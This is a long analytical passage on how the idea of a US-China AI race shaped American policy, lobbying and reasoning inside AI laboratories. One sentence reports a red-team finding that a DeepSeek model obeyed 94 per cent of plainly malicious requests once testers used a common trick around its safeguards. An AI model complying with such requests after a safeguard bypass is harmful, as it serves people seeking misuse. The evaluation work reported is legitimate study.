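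Sullivan's wording changed what would count as success. Officials can measure a two-generation lead and relax a control once they have it. If the goal is instead the largest possible lead, no lead is enough to meet it, and any Chinese progress looks like a failure of American policy even if the United States is progressing faster.

The Commerce Department issued its new rule three weeks later, on 7 October. Companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including chips made abroad with American technology, and the equipment for making advanced chips. Officials would start from a presumption of denial for most of these sales. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories produce such chips. The department gave China's military modernisation and human rights abuses as its reasons, and one of its officials also cited China's goal, set out in a Chinese planning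 document, of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

The administration tightened the controls every year after that. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes how it closed loopholes for slightly weaker chips and negotiated parallel controls with Japan and the Netherlands, the two countries NSCAI had singled out. In November 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another advisory body to Congress, wanted the "presumption of denial" for listed chips replaced with a stricter "policy of denial", which would bar sales of certain chips that officials judged potentially harmful (Breaking Defense, 2025). By then the Trump administration was loosening some of the controls.

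The House Select Committee on the CCP still reasons much as NSCAI did. It argues that the United States and its allies control the "key chokepoints" that will determine whether China can achieve "durable leadership" in AI, and it blames gaps in policy and enforcement for the failure to exploit these chokepoints fully.

### From a lead in chips to a race for AGI

The 2021 report and the 2022 rule concerned AI and computing in general. AGI became an official aim only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Transformer reports that senior members of the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI, and that three ideas spread through policy circles: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a paper by RAND researchers on AGI and national security as one source for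 the new weapons and defences that believers expect such an advantage to include. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. It directed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, warned that they otherwise risked losing ground to strategic competitors, and treated chips, electricity and foreign researchers' visas as security matters. It also had the government's AI Safety Institute test new frontier models, and accompanying rules barred agencies from some uses of AI. Biden's officials evidently thought they could pursue the race and regulate AI at the same time. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had held with Biden's top officials came back to the subject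 of China.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further a month after the memorandum. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. The first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 was about AGI, MeriTalk reports. In its *Recommendations*, the commission asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

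The commission attached two practical measures. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts, along with money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system for military orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. A congressional aide could write either measure into a bill without deciding whether China was trying to build AGI.

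President Trump replaced Biden's approach to regulation but kept the premise that the US was in an AI race. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to write a plan to achieve this. Six months later they published the AI Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". As with NSCAI, their instructions already included the conclusion, but they could choose the means. They chose to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, build infrastructure faster and have the government, especially the Pentagon, buy more AI.

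In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI systems. His order describes a race for global technology dominance and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The China commission had made the same comparison a year earlier, when it asked Congress to create an AGI programme. Congress had not done so, and Genesis is meant to speed up scientific research instead.

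Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI directive of January 2026 treats military AI as a race in which the faster side wins. He ordered the armed forces to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its operators intend. In 2021 NSCAI had written hundreds of pages to persuade Congress that the United States might fall behind, but Hegseth took the race as given.

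### One claim in three reports

The China commission's publications on AGI show how the claim that China is racing the United States to AGI changes as it passes from one official document to the next.

The commission's 2024 recommendation depends on the premise that China is racing the United States to AGI, but the evidence for that premise was weak. The Decoder reported that the commission described the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical technologies taken together, put the United States ahead in AI models, and pointed to many Chinese efforts, some state-led and some apparently private, to develop advanced models. Those efforts show that China is building advanced AI, but not that its government wants AGI as the commission defined it, meaning systems that equal or exceed people "across all cognitive domains" and "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

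Sixteen months later the commission published a staff paper, *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), that treats the same question more carefully. It repeats the 2024 definition, with "surpass" in place of "usurp", and then separates AGI from what Chinese officials call "general AI". The Chinese term is often translated as AGI, but Chinese officials use it to mean broadly capable AI and do not equate it with human intelligence. Luong takes this point from a 2022 CSET study, which was available when the commission made its 2024 recommendation. *Two Loops* describes Beijing's approach as "a fundamentally different theory of how AI leadership is won", through adoption throughout the economy instead of one breakthrough model.

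Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or adopted it because American controls left it short of chips. The largest American training run the paper lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. That gap could reflect a government that did not care about reaching AGI first, or one that cared a great deal but could not buy the hardware. Kyle Chan drew a different lesson in testimony to the House Select Committee on China, saying that if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, the United States "would hold the decisive advantage".

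The paper keeps the idea of a contest. Luong begins by describing the two countries as "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades, and warns that the United States could lose "the race to a global user base". The goal of the race has changed from building a machine that outthinks everyone to winning customers and setting technical standards.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, continues in this direction. Its AI chapter is titled "Silicon to Sovereignty", and the subtitle refers to a Chinese bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights", that is, from the chip to the finished model. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) (roughly, "Annual congressional report on China released") summarises the main proposals. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need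 independent security tests and time-limited approval before Americans could use them in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not take up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The summary mentions no programme to build AGI.

In two years, the commission's main worry about AI went from China reaching AGI first to China supplying the models Americans use and making its own chips. Evidence for one of these dangers is not evidence for the other, because a Chinese model could spread through American companies without bringing Beijing any closer to AGI. A legislator who remembers only that the commission keeps warning about Chinese AI could easily mistake the later reports for confirmation of the first.

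Other congressional reports disagree about how China caught up. In a joint report on Chinese models published two days after the commission's report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models, mainly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Luong had given Chinese laboratories more credit, for popularising techniques that are now standard in leading models everywhere. Both accounts can be true, but they lead to different policies. Guarding American models would slow China down if it is mostly copying, but would achieve much less if Chinese laboratories can innovate at the frontier by themselves.

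The committee chairmen open the joint report with the story of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. The comparison is reasonable on cost and dependence but weaker on security, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own computers with no connection to the developer, which is harder with network equipment that the maker services and updates. The committee argues, however, that ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour in such models. Part of its evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all of it, just as they couldn't check estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

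Bodies that publish annual reports also cite their own earlier work. In August 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published *The People's Republic of Data*, a staff brief on how Beijing turns data into an economic asset. In its announcement, the commission noted that it had first raised part of the problem in its 2024 annual report. That November, it gave data a separate chapter in its annual report. This is normal for a standing commission and often useful, but the three documents may agree because they share an origin, and a reader who counts them as three separate confirmations will be too confident.

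### The people who moved between institutes and government

A few people worked on several of these documents. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He founded CSET in 2019, served on NSCAI, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and became head of RAND in July 2022. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the White House, where Chhabra directed technology policy at the National Security Council and Buchanan later became the president's special adviser on AI. Chhabra has since joined Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

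According to a *WIRED* report cited by Transformer, the key work behind the October 2022 controls can be traced to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including these three. Matheny left for RAND three months before the rule appeared, so any part he played was in preparing it.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and concentrates on global catastrophic risks. It gave CSET $55 million to get started and has also funded RAND. It funds the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which published this criticism of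 the foundation's influence and discloses the funding.

These connections show that a group with similar views had access to power, but not that anyone gave orders. The foundation's interests also don't simply favor racing. Someone who fears that AGI could be catastrophic has reason to want everyone to build it more slowly, and may favor chip controls because they slow at least one competitor. The more realistic worry is that if the people who write a report, fund the follow-up research and draft the regulation all start from the same idea, they may not notice if it is wrong, because nobody has the job of questioning it.

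The Trump White House has ties to a different network. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, was a PayPal executive who helped build the company with Peter Thiel. He has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, was a managing director at Scale AI, a company that sells data and AI services to the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign.

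Jacob Helberg connects this network directly to the documents. He was a member of the China commission when it called for a race to AGI, advised the chief executive of Palantir, and then became a senior State Department official under Trump. The commission's other members also have political ties, since congressional leaders appoint them. According to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Mike Kuiken, a former national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, received his seat from Schumer. Kuiken was the commission's vice chair by November 2026.

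The financial interest is more obvious in this second group, since some of its members have worked for or invested in companies that gain when the government buys AI or regulates it less. Its members also disagree with the Biden officials about what the race is for. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell American chips widely instead of withholding them.

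This disagreement limits what the network theory can explain. The officials with ties to CSET and Open Philanthropy left the government in January 2025, and their successors reversed several of their policies but kept the premise of a race. So that premise does not depend on that group or its beliefs about AGI. It is also vague enough to support opposite policies on the same chip.

### The evidence officials had

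Officials in both administrations could reply that they were responding to facts that deserve to be taken seriously even without a theory about superintelligence. China's government set a public target for 2030, and American AI companies relied on chips from Taiwan, which China claims. In its 2026 report, the China commission described the Chinese military as actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which follows a CNBC report. RAND expected in 2025 that China would remain at least a close second in AI.

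There is also good evidence that Chinese leaders began to hurry. *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything* (2025), a *Wall Street Journal* report republished in Hindustan Times, describes how Beijing pressed technology executives from the spring of 2024. Ten government agencies called one leading AI company in a single month, all urging it to act on home-grown models. The government relaxed regulations, provided funding and rushed to install computing power.

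This pressure began about a year and a half after the October 2022 controls, so it can't justify them, though it can help to justify what Biden and the China commission wrote in late 2024. The controls may have helped to cause the pressure, since the *Journal* lists American chip restrictions among the things that worried China's leaders at the time. The case for the controls has to rest on what officials knew in 2022, chiefly China's published ambitions, its military's interest in computing and its dependence on foreign chipmaking tools. Those facts make a respectable case for denying advanced chips to a rival's armed forces.

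The later documents added the claim that China's government is racing to build AGI, for which the evidence is much weaker. RAND itself noted in 2025 that people in Washington sometimes speak of a "race to AGI", while discussion in Beijing is less abstract and focuses on economic and industrial uses.

Some of the best criticism of the race framing came from the institutes that critics accuse of spreading it. CSET ran the studies that counted how often the press and officials described AI as a race, and its researchers made the point about Chinese terms that Luong later used. In 2023 Helen Toner, then a director at CSET, argued in *Foreign Affairs* with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding that Americans overestimated Chinese AI and that regulation would not make the United States lose its lead. Open Philanthropy's funding evidently did not produce a uniform position. But NSCAI's recommendations came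 with clauses for the defence act, which articles arguing that the race is exaggerated seldom include.

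## How companies use the China argument in fights over regulation and money

Since 2017, technology executives and investors have cited Chinese competition when asking US officials not to restrict facial recognition, to buy more military software, to support data centres and to stop states from regulating AI. *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, is the fullest history of these appeals. It traces who promoted the idea of an AI race from 2017 to 2025 and what they wanted from it.

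Researchers have compared what people said about China in hearings, advertisements, essays and policy papers with what the same people were asking for at the time, and with the contracts and investments that followed. According to a version of the research published in Transformer, technology companies first used the China argument to head off regulation, and defence contractors used it to sell AI to the Pentagon. Biden's officials then used it to support chip controls, and Trump's used it to support deregulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes, in a passage reprinted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that many prominent promoters "stand to benefit from it directly", through investments, looser regulation and other influence.

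A history of this kind can show that people gained from a story they told, but it can't show that this was why they told it. The Transformer article acknowledges that some of them are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It collects cases in which somebody invoked China, so it gives little idea of how often the argument fails or how often companies get their way without it. Hashim edits Transformer, which discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the centre where Lu works as a journalist. That funding would be a reason to treat the foundation leniently, but the article doesn't seem to do so.

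The China argument can be true even when a company profits from making it. Two more useful questions are whether the company's request would do anything about China, and whether the company would have made the same request regardless of China.

### The first pitches

According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that his company could match it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch. Altman could have pointed to the national AI plan that China published that July, but its goal of AI leadership by 2030 is very different from a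 crash programme to build AGI.

People at OpenAI also discussed getting money from several governments at once. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, which draws on the same *New Yorker* report, describes Page Hedley, then a policy adviser, presenting ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed that the company could instead enrich itself by playing China, Russia and other powers against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, called the plan "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation had to fund the company.

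In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Under OpenAI's idea, all the governments might prefer that nobody paid, but each would fear refusing while its rivals bought in. Clark said that this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Selling to governments in this way would start a race between them even if none existed before. OpenAI calls this description of its discussions "ridiculous" and says that people only discussed ideas and took no such plan seriously. Former employees dispute that. No bidding war took place, so the episode is evidence of what people at the company were willing to consider in its early years.

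Mark Zuckerberg publicly used the China argument on 10 April 2018, when two Senate committees questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users. The official record, the US Senate's *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2018), shows that he was asked which laws might prevent a repeat and offered three principles, the third of which was to protect innovation. He accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition. But he said American companies still had to be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

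A news photographer captured the notes Zuckerberg had brought with him, which also used China to argue against antitrust law, a subject unrelated to face recognition or the scandal. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* quotes the line he had ready in case a senator proposed splitting up his company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". He seems to have regarded China as a threat when Congress was considering rules, but Quartz points out that he had spent years courting Beijing and that Facebook had reportedly been developing censorship software in the hope of entering the Chinese market.

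His prediction was sounder than the argument he based on it. China already had three companies worth a billion dollars or more that worked only on facial recognition, and the United States had none. On the day of the hearing, Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, apologised for failing to promote "core socialist values" on his news app and promised to increase the number of his censors from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance also owns TikTok, which became one of Facebook's most serious rivals. But the Chinese facial recognition companies owed much of their success to government purchases for public surveillance, and weaker privacy rules for Facebook would not have given American companies a similar customer.

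The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, later found that companies and security officials were citing the race to argue against antitrust and privacy rules and for state support of AI development. It said a sporadic talking point had become an institutional position, backed by joint initiatives between government, the military and technology companies.

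### Selling to the Pentagon

Defence contractors have a more direct interest, because they sell what they say the country needs. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer reports that during this period Palantir won Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale received one worth $249 million in 2022.

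Wang's figure resembles Robert Kahn's 1982 claim that Japan planned to outspend the United States five to one on general-purpose AI. Such ratios depend on what the speaker counts. Private investment has heavily favored the United States. Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, while Zhipu AI, one of China's best-known AI developers, raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market flotation. Wang's ratio could hold only for a narrower category, such as government or military spending.

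On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's then chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code at the bottom linked to a letter about China's growing capabilities, with a five-point plan for winning. The word "war" helps a company like Scale because it implies a need for government procurement, whereas a commercial race would mostly require researchers and customers. Wang may well have believed every word, and a real military threat would be a good reason to buy from competent suppliers. Still, the Pentagon can't rely on suppliers to judge the size of the threat, because they profit when it buys more.

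Investors have also profited from the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote that a lead of months could be decisive, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion. Backing his forecast with money suggests that he was sincere, but it also means that he now profits when others act on the forecast, whether or not China is racing.

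### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Congress began to seriously consider regulating AI after the release of ChatGPT. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings into themes. Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in the service of the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the last of these ideas "AI nationalism".

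Witnesses used China to raise two different concerns about regulation. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, asked senators to balance national security and the dangers of misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead", reflecting the familiar worry that rules would slow Americans down while China carried on. Rijul Gupta, the head of an AI company called Deep Media, warned the senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". He contrasted China's state-driven approach with an American tradition of leaving things to the market, suggesting that regulation could make the country resemble China. Both concerns might be true of different rules, but a senator who accepted both would find very little regulation that was safe to support.

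Some senators adopted the theme. Chris Coons, a Democrat, said that China insisted on AI that reinforced the values of its Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy. But when the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, explained why he did not expect a pause in AI development, he blamed a "gold rush" among developers. He was describing commercial competition with no rules, which Congress could have changed.

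Leach's study is better evidence of which arguments were made at the hearings than of who introduced them. Coons may have held his view of China long before he heard any of these witnesses. Leach gives representative quotations but no counts, so "frequently" is Leach's own judgement, and Leach is openly hostile to the industry. Leach also counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, although 21 people testified, and classes two academics, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, partly as industry. Both are among the best-known critics of the big AI companies, and Bengio had signed a public letter asking laboratories to pause. Company executives were still the largest group, but they dominated the hearings less than the ten-of-sixteen figure suggests.

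### OpenAI's requests in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for public comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan, and OpenAI replied in March. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and found that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal. The company told the administration that its policies could ensure that American AI "built on democratic principles" prevailed over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", meaning AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. Some of the requests have much more to do with China than others.

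OpenAI wanted relief from state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Following fifty sets of rules does take more time and money than following one, but OpenAI would have the same reason to want relief if its only competitors were Google and Anthropic. Competition with China strengthens the case only if the delay caused by state laws is long compared with the American lead.

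OpenAI asked the government to protect AI developers' right to train on copyrighted material without permission. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and Americans could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The worry has some basis, since Chinese laboratories are unlikely to pay American authors. But having to pay for books and articles would raise AI companies' expenses more than it would slow their work, and OpenAI had already signed licences with several large publishers. The request concerns how authors and AI companies divide the proceeds of a product, and a foreign company's refusal to pay does not weaken authors' claim to a share.

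The race with China is most closely connected to companies' requests on electricity and data centres. Computing power limits what a laboratory can train, and the government can speed up permits and power lines. But the United States also needs the least help in this area. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and estimates that America has ten times China's computing power and a growing advantage. A supporter of faster construction could reasonably reply that America leads because it builds, and should keep building. But that is an argument for staying ahead, whereas OpenAI presented its requests as necessary to avoid defeat.

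OpenAI also urged the government to use more AI and to help spread American AI abroad. Agencies that adopt useful tools may well become more effective, and Chinese models compete for foreign users, but both measures would also bring customers to OpenAI.

OpenAI wanted much more from the government than permits. NonZero Newsletter had one of OpenAI's own models summarise what the company wanted, and the summary listed tax credits, loans, guarantees and money from sovereign wealth funds, along with "offtake agreements to stabilize demand for AI compute". In an offtake agreement, a buyer promises in advance to purchase what a plant will produce, so the government would be guaranteeing demand for data centres before anyone knew whether there would be enough private customers. According to the same summary, OpenAI describes the burden of complying with rules as a national security risk that benefits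 China.

A guaranteed buyer is very valuable to the AI industry. The research institute Data & Society (2026) explains that lenders have accepted AI chips as collateral for data centre loans, and that the rental and resale value of those chips fluctuates. If demand for AI disappoints and revenue stops coming in, the chips could lose their value just when lenders need the collateral. Offtake agreements, which guarantee a buyer, would move part of that risk to taxpayers. This would help OpenAI and its creditors even if China stopped developing AI, which is a good reason to judge the proposal first as a business subsidy.

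AI Now Institute's *AI arms race 2.0* argues that American AI companies gain most when economic and security goals merge, because they become candidates for patronage from their own government and perhaps from other countries that hope to keep up. This resembles what Brockman reportedly had in mind, except that governments now make the offers themselves.

Companies use the China argument to support opposing positions on chip exports. Anthropic has cited the threat from China to ask for tighter limits, while a trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted them, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling. Phenomenal World (2025), a journal of political economy, attributes part of the pressure for looser controls to American technology companies that had earned as much as they could under the existing ones and were looking for buyers abroad.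 In each case, the company's view of how to beat China fits its commercial position fairly well. Anthropic, for example, sells no chips, and the controls also hold back some of its competitors.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. It was the first American proposal of its kind, according to Transformer. Andreessen Horowitz, which has large stakes in AI, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had earlier written an essay against AI safety regulation in which he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk posed by AI.

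OpenAI also opposed the bill. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts this with Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, when he called regulation "essential". Fifteen months later, the institute writes, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. OpenAI answered that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. This position was consistent, but it was easy to hold while Congress was passing no such rules.

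Anthropic believed in a race with China at least as firmly as its competitors did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Yet Anthropic told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Two companies with similar views about China took different positions on the bill, so those views alone can't explain either company's position.

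Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to its design, saying that it singled out models for their size and cost, whatever people used them for, and that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also cited the state's economy, noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California. Warnings about China may have made it easier for legislators and donors to oppose a safety bill in public, but there is no good evidence that the warnings changed the result.

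The reasoning behind the warnings was also weak. If America has ten times China's computing power, a safety rule that used up 5 per cent of American capacity would still leave it with 9.5 times as much. A stronger objection is that a long approval process could shorten a lead of a few months, however many chips the leader owned. But SB 1047 would have required testing, which the large companies already did to some extent, and not a state agency's approval of each model.

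Industry opposition to such rules does not depend on the China argument. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that AI companies most often influence regulation by shaping the story people tell about it and by evading existing law. Phrases such as "regulation stifles innovation" and "red tape" dominated these stories. Companies made the same complaints long before anyone worried about Chinese AI, and competition with China adds urgency to them.

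### Ten years without state laws

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. He had promised during the campaign to revoke the order, so R1 cannot have been the reason. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

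That spring House Republicans also added a clause to the year's main budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill in May. The clause's leading supporter in the Senate was Ted Cruz, who had said at the "Winning the AI Race" hearing earlier that month that the way to beat China was to outrace it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites that hearing alongside Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February, in which he warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements on Facebook and television about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

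The strongest part of this case is the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because fifty definitions of a high-risk system would especially burden small companies. But the usual remedy is one national law, and the clause would have removed state laws without putting a national one in their place. Companies may reasonably say that differing state laws slow them down, but that does not mean they need ten years without any.

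On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium clause, and Cruz voted with the majority. Republican governors and attorneys general had objected to losing their powers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, and child safety groups wanted to protect other state laws. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The moratorium is a clear counterexample, because it failed even though the House, the White House and some of the richest companies in the world supported the China argument for it.

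The China argument had more success with President Trump than with the Senate. In November 2025 he wrote on social media that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the states' rules, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order needed only the approval of Trump, who already agreed with the argument. It was a weaker measure than the one the Senate had rejected, because an executive order cannot cancel a state law as an act of Congress could.

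### The order Trump delayed

On 21 May 2026, Trump cited the American lead over China as his reason for putting off signing another AI order, which would give the government access to companies' models. He signed it on 2 June. According to press reports, the draft had provided for between 14 and 90 days of access, and the final text provides for 30.

The China argument is easier to see in this decision than in the other two because the president himself gave it as the reason for waiting. However, it didn't stop the order. The draft's limits were 14 and 90 days and the final figure was 30, so whether the companies won anything depends on which figure they had expected. A developer planning for 90 days gained two months, while one that had hoped for 14 lost about two weeks.

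Concern about China would explain a shorter period, but so would companies' ordinary wish to control their release dates, so the change alone doesn't reveal the motive. Trump had cited the lead as a reason to hesitate, but a lead of several months leaves room for a 30-day examination, especially if a company can keep preparing its release while officials look at the model.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

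After the Senate rejected the moratorium, technology companies and investors put much more money into elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched one called Leading the Future in August 2025, a month after the vote, and it raised more than $100 million for the November 2026 midterm elections. It promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

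Meta founded two super PACs of its own, one focused on AI policy in California and the other supporting state candidates who share the company's positions. This focus on the states suggests that the money is meant to influence AI regulation more than competition with China. State legislatures write the AI laws that Congress declined to block, but they have little influence over chip exports, the armed forces or anything else that bears directly on China.

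These sums are much larger than the companies' earlier political gifts. Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave $1 million each, as did Altman and Karp personally. Leading the Future alone raised more than ten times what those eight donors gave together. A super PAC can also have an effect without winning a race, if a legislator decides not to sponsor an AI bill for fear of becoming its next target. That legislator may never have considered whether the bill would help China.

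By the spring of 2026 industry groups were using the China argument against their critics as well as against bills. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, chief executive of the American Edge Project, said that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign to turn Americans against data centres, and that lawmakers such as Sanders were "walking right into it". Foreign governments do run influence campaigns, and one against American data centres is possible. But a town that objects to a data centre over its water or electricity bills has the same grievance even if Beijing welcomes the objection.

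## How the race story works inside AI laboratories

Employees of AI laboratories hear the same story about China that their companies tell in Washington. Some of them use it to explain why they spend their careers building a technology that they think might kill everyone. The evidence of their reasoning comes mostly from executives' essays, company documents and people who have resigned, so it shows which arguments circulate in the laboratories but not how many employees believe them.

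### Reasons to build something dangerous

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that his own company makes some of the most advanced language models, and that AI was already doing 90 per cent of the programming behind its products. Amodei called the coming period "both turbulent and inevitable", and if powerful AI is inevitable, its builders are responsible only for how well they build it.

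The physicist Max Tegmark has noticed this reasoning in the AI safety community, the people who work on preventing AI disasters. One camp, he writes, holds that superintelligence is inevitable for one reason or another, so their own group had better build it. The reasoning doesn't depend on China, and at OpenAI, at least, it predates the use of China as the rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he saw almost no way to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Two years after writing it, Altman was telling intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI programme.

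The argument works only if the rival would do a worse job. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, offers some evidence that Chinese laboratories would. Only three of China's 13 leading laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. An American government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises. The figures also concern the misuse of existing models, and don't show that a Chinese laboratory would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

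An extra competitor may also make everyone hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless laboratory would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careful one a 10 per cent chance. If a careful laboratory enters the field and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 30 to 20 per cent. But if the closer competition raises each laboratory's risk by half, to 45 and 15 per cent, the overall risk returns to 30 per cent. Anyone who joins a careful laboratory to reduce the risk therefore needs to estimate how much the newcomer speeds up the others.

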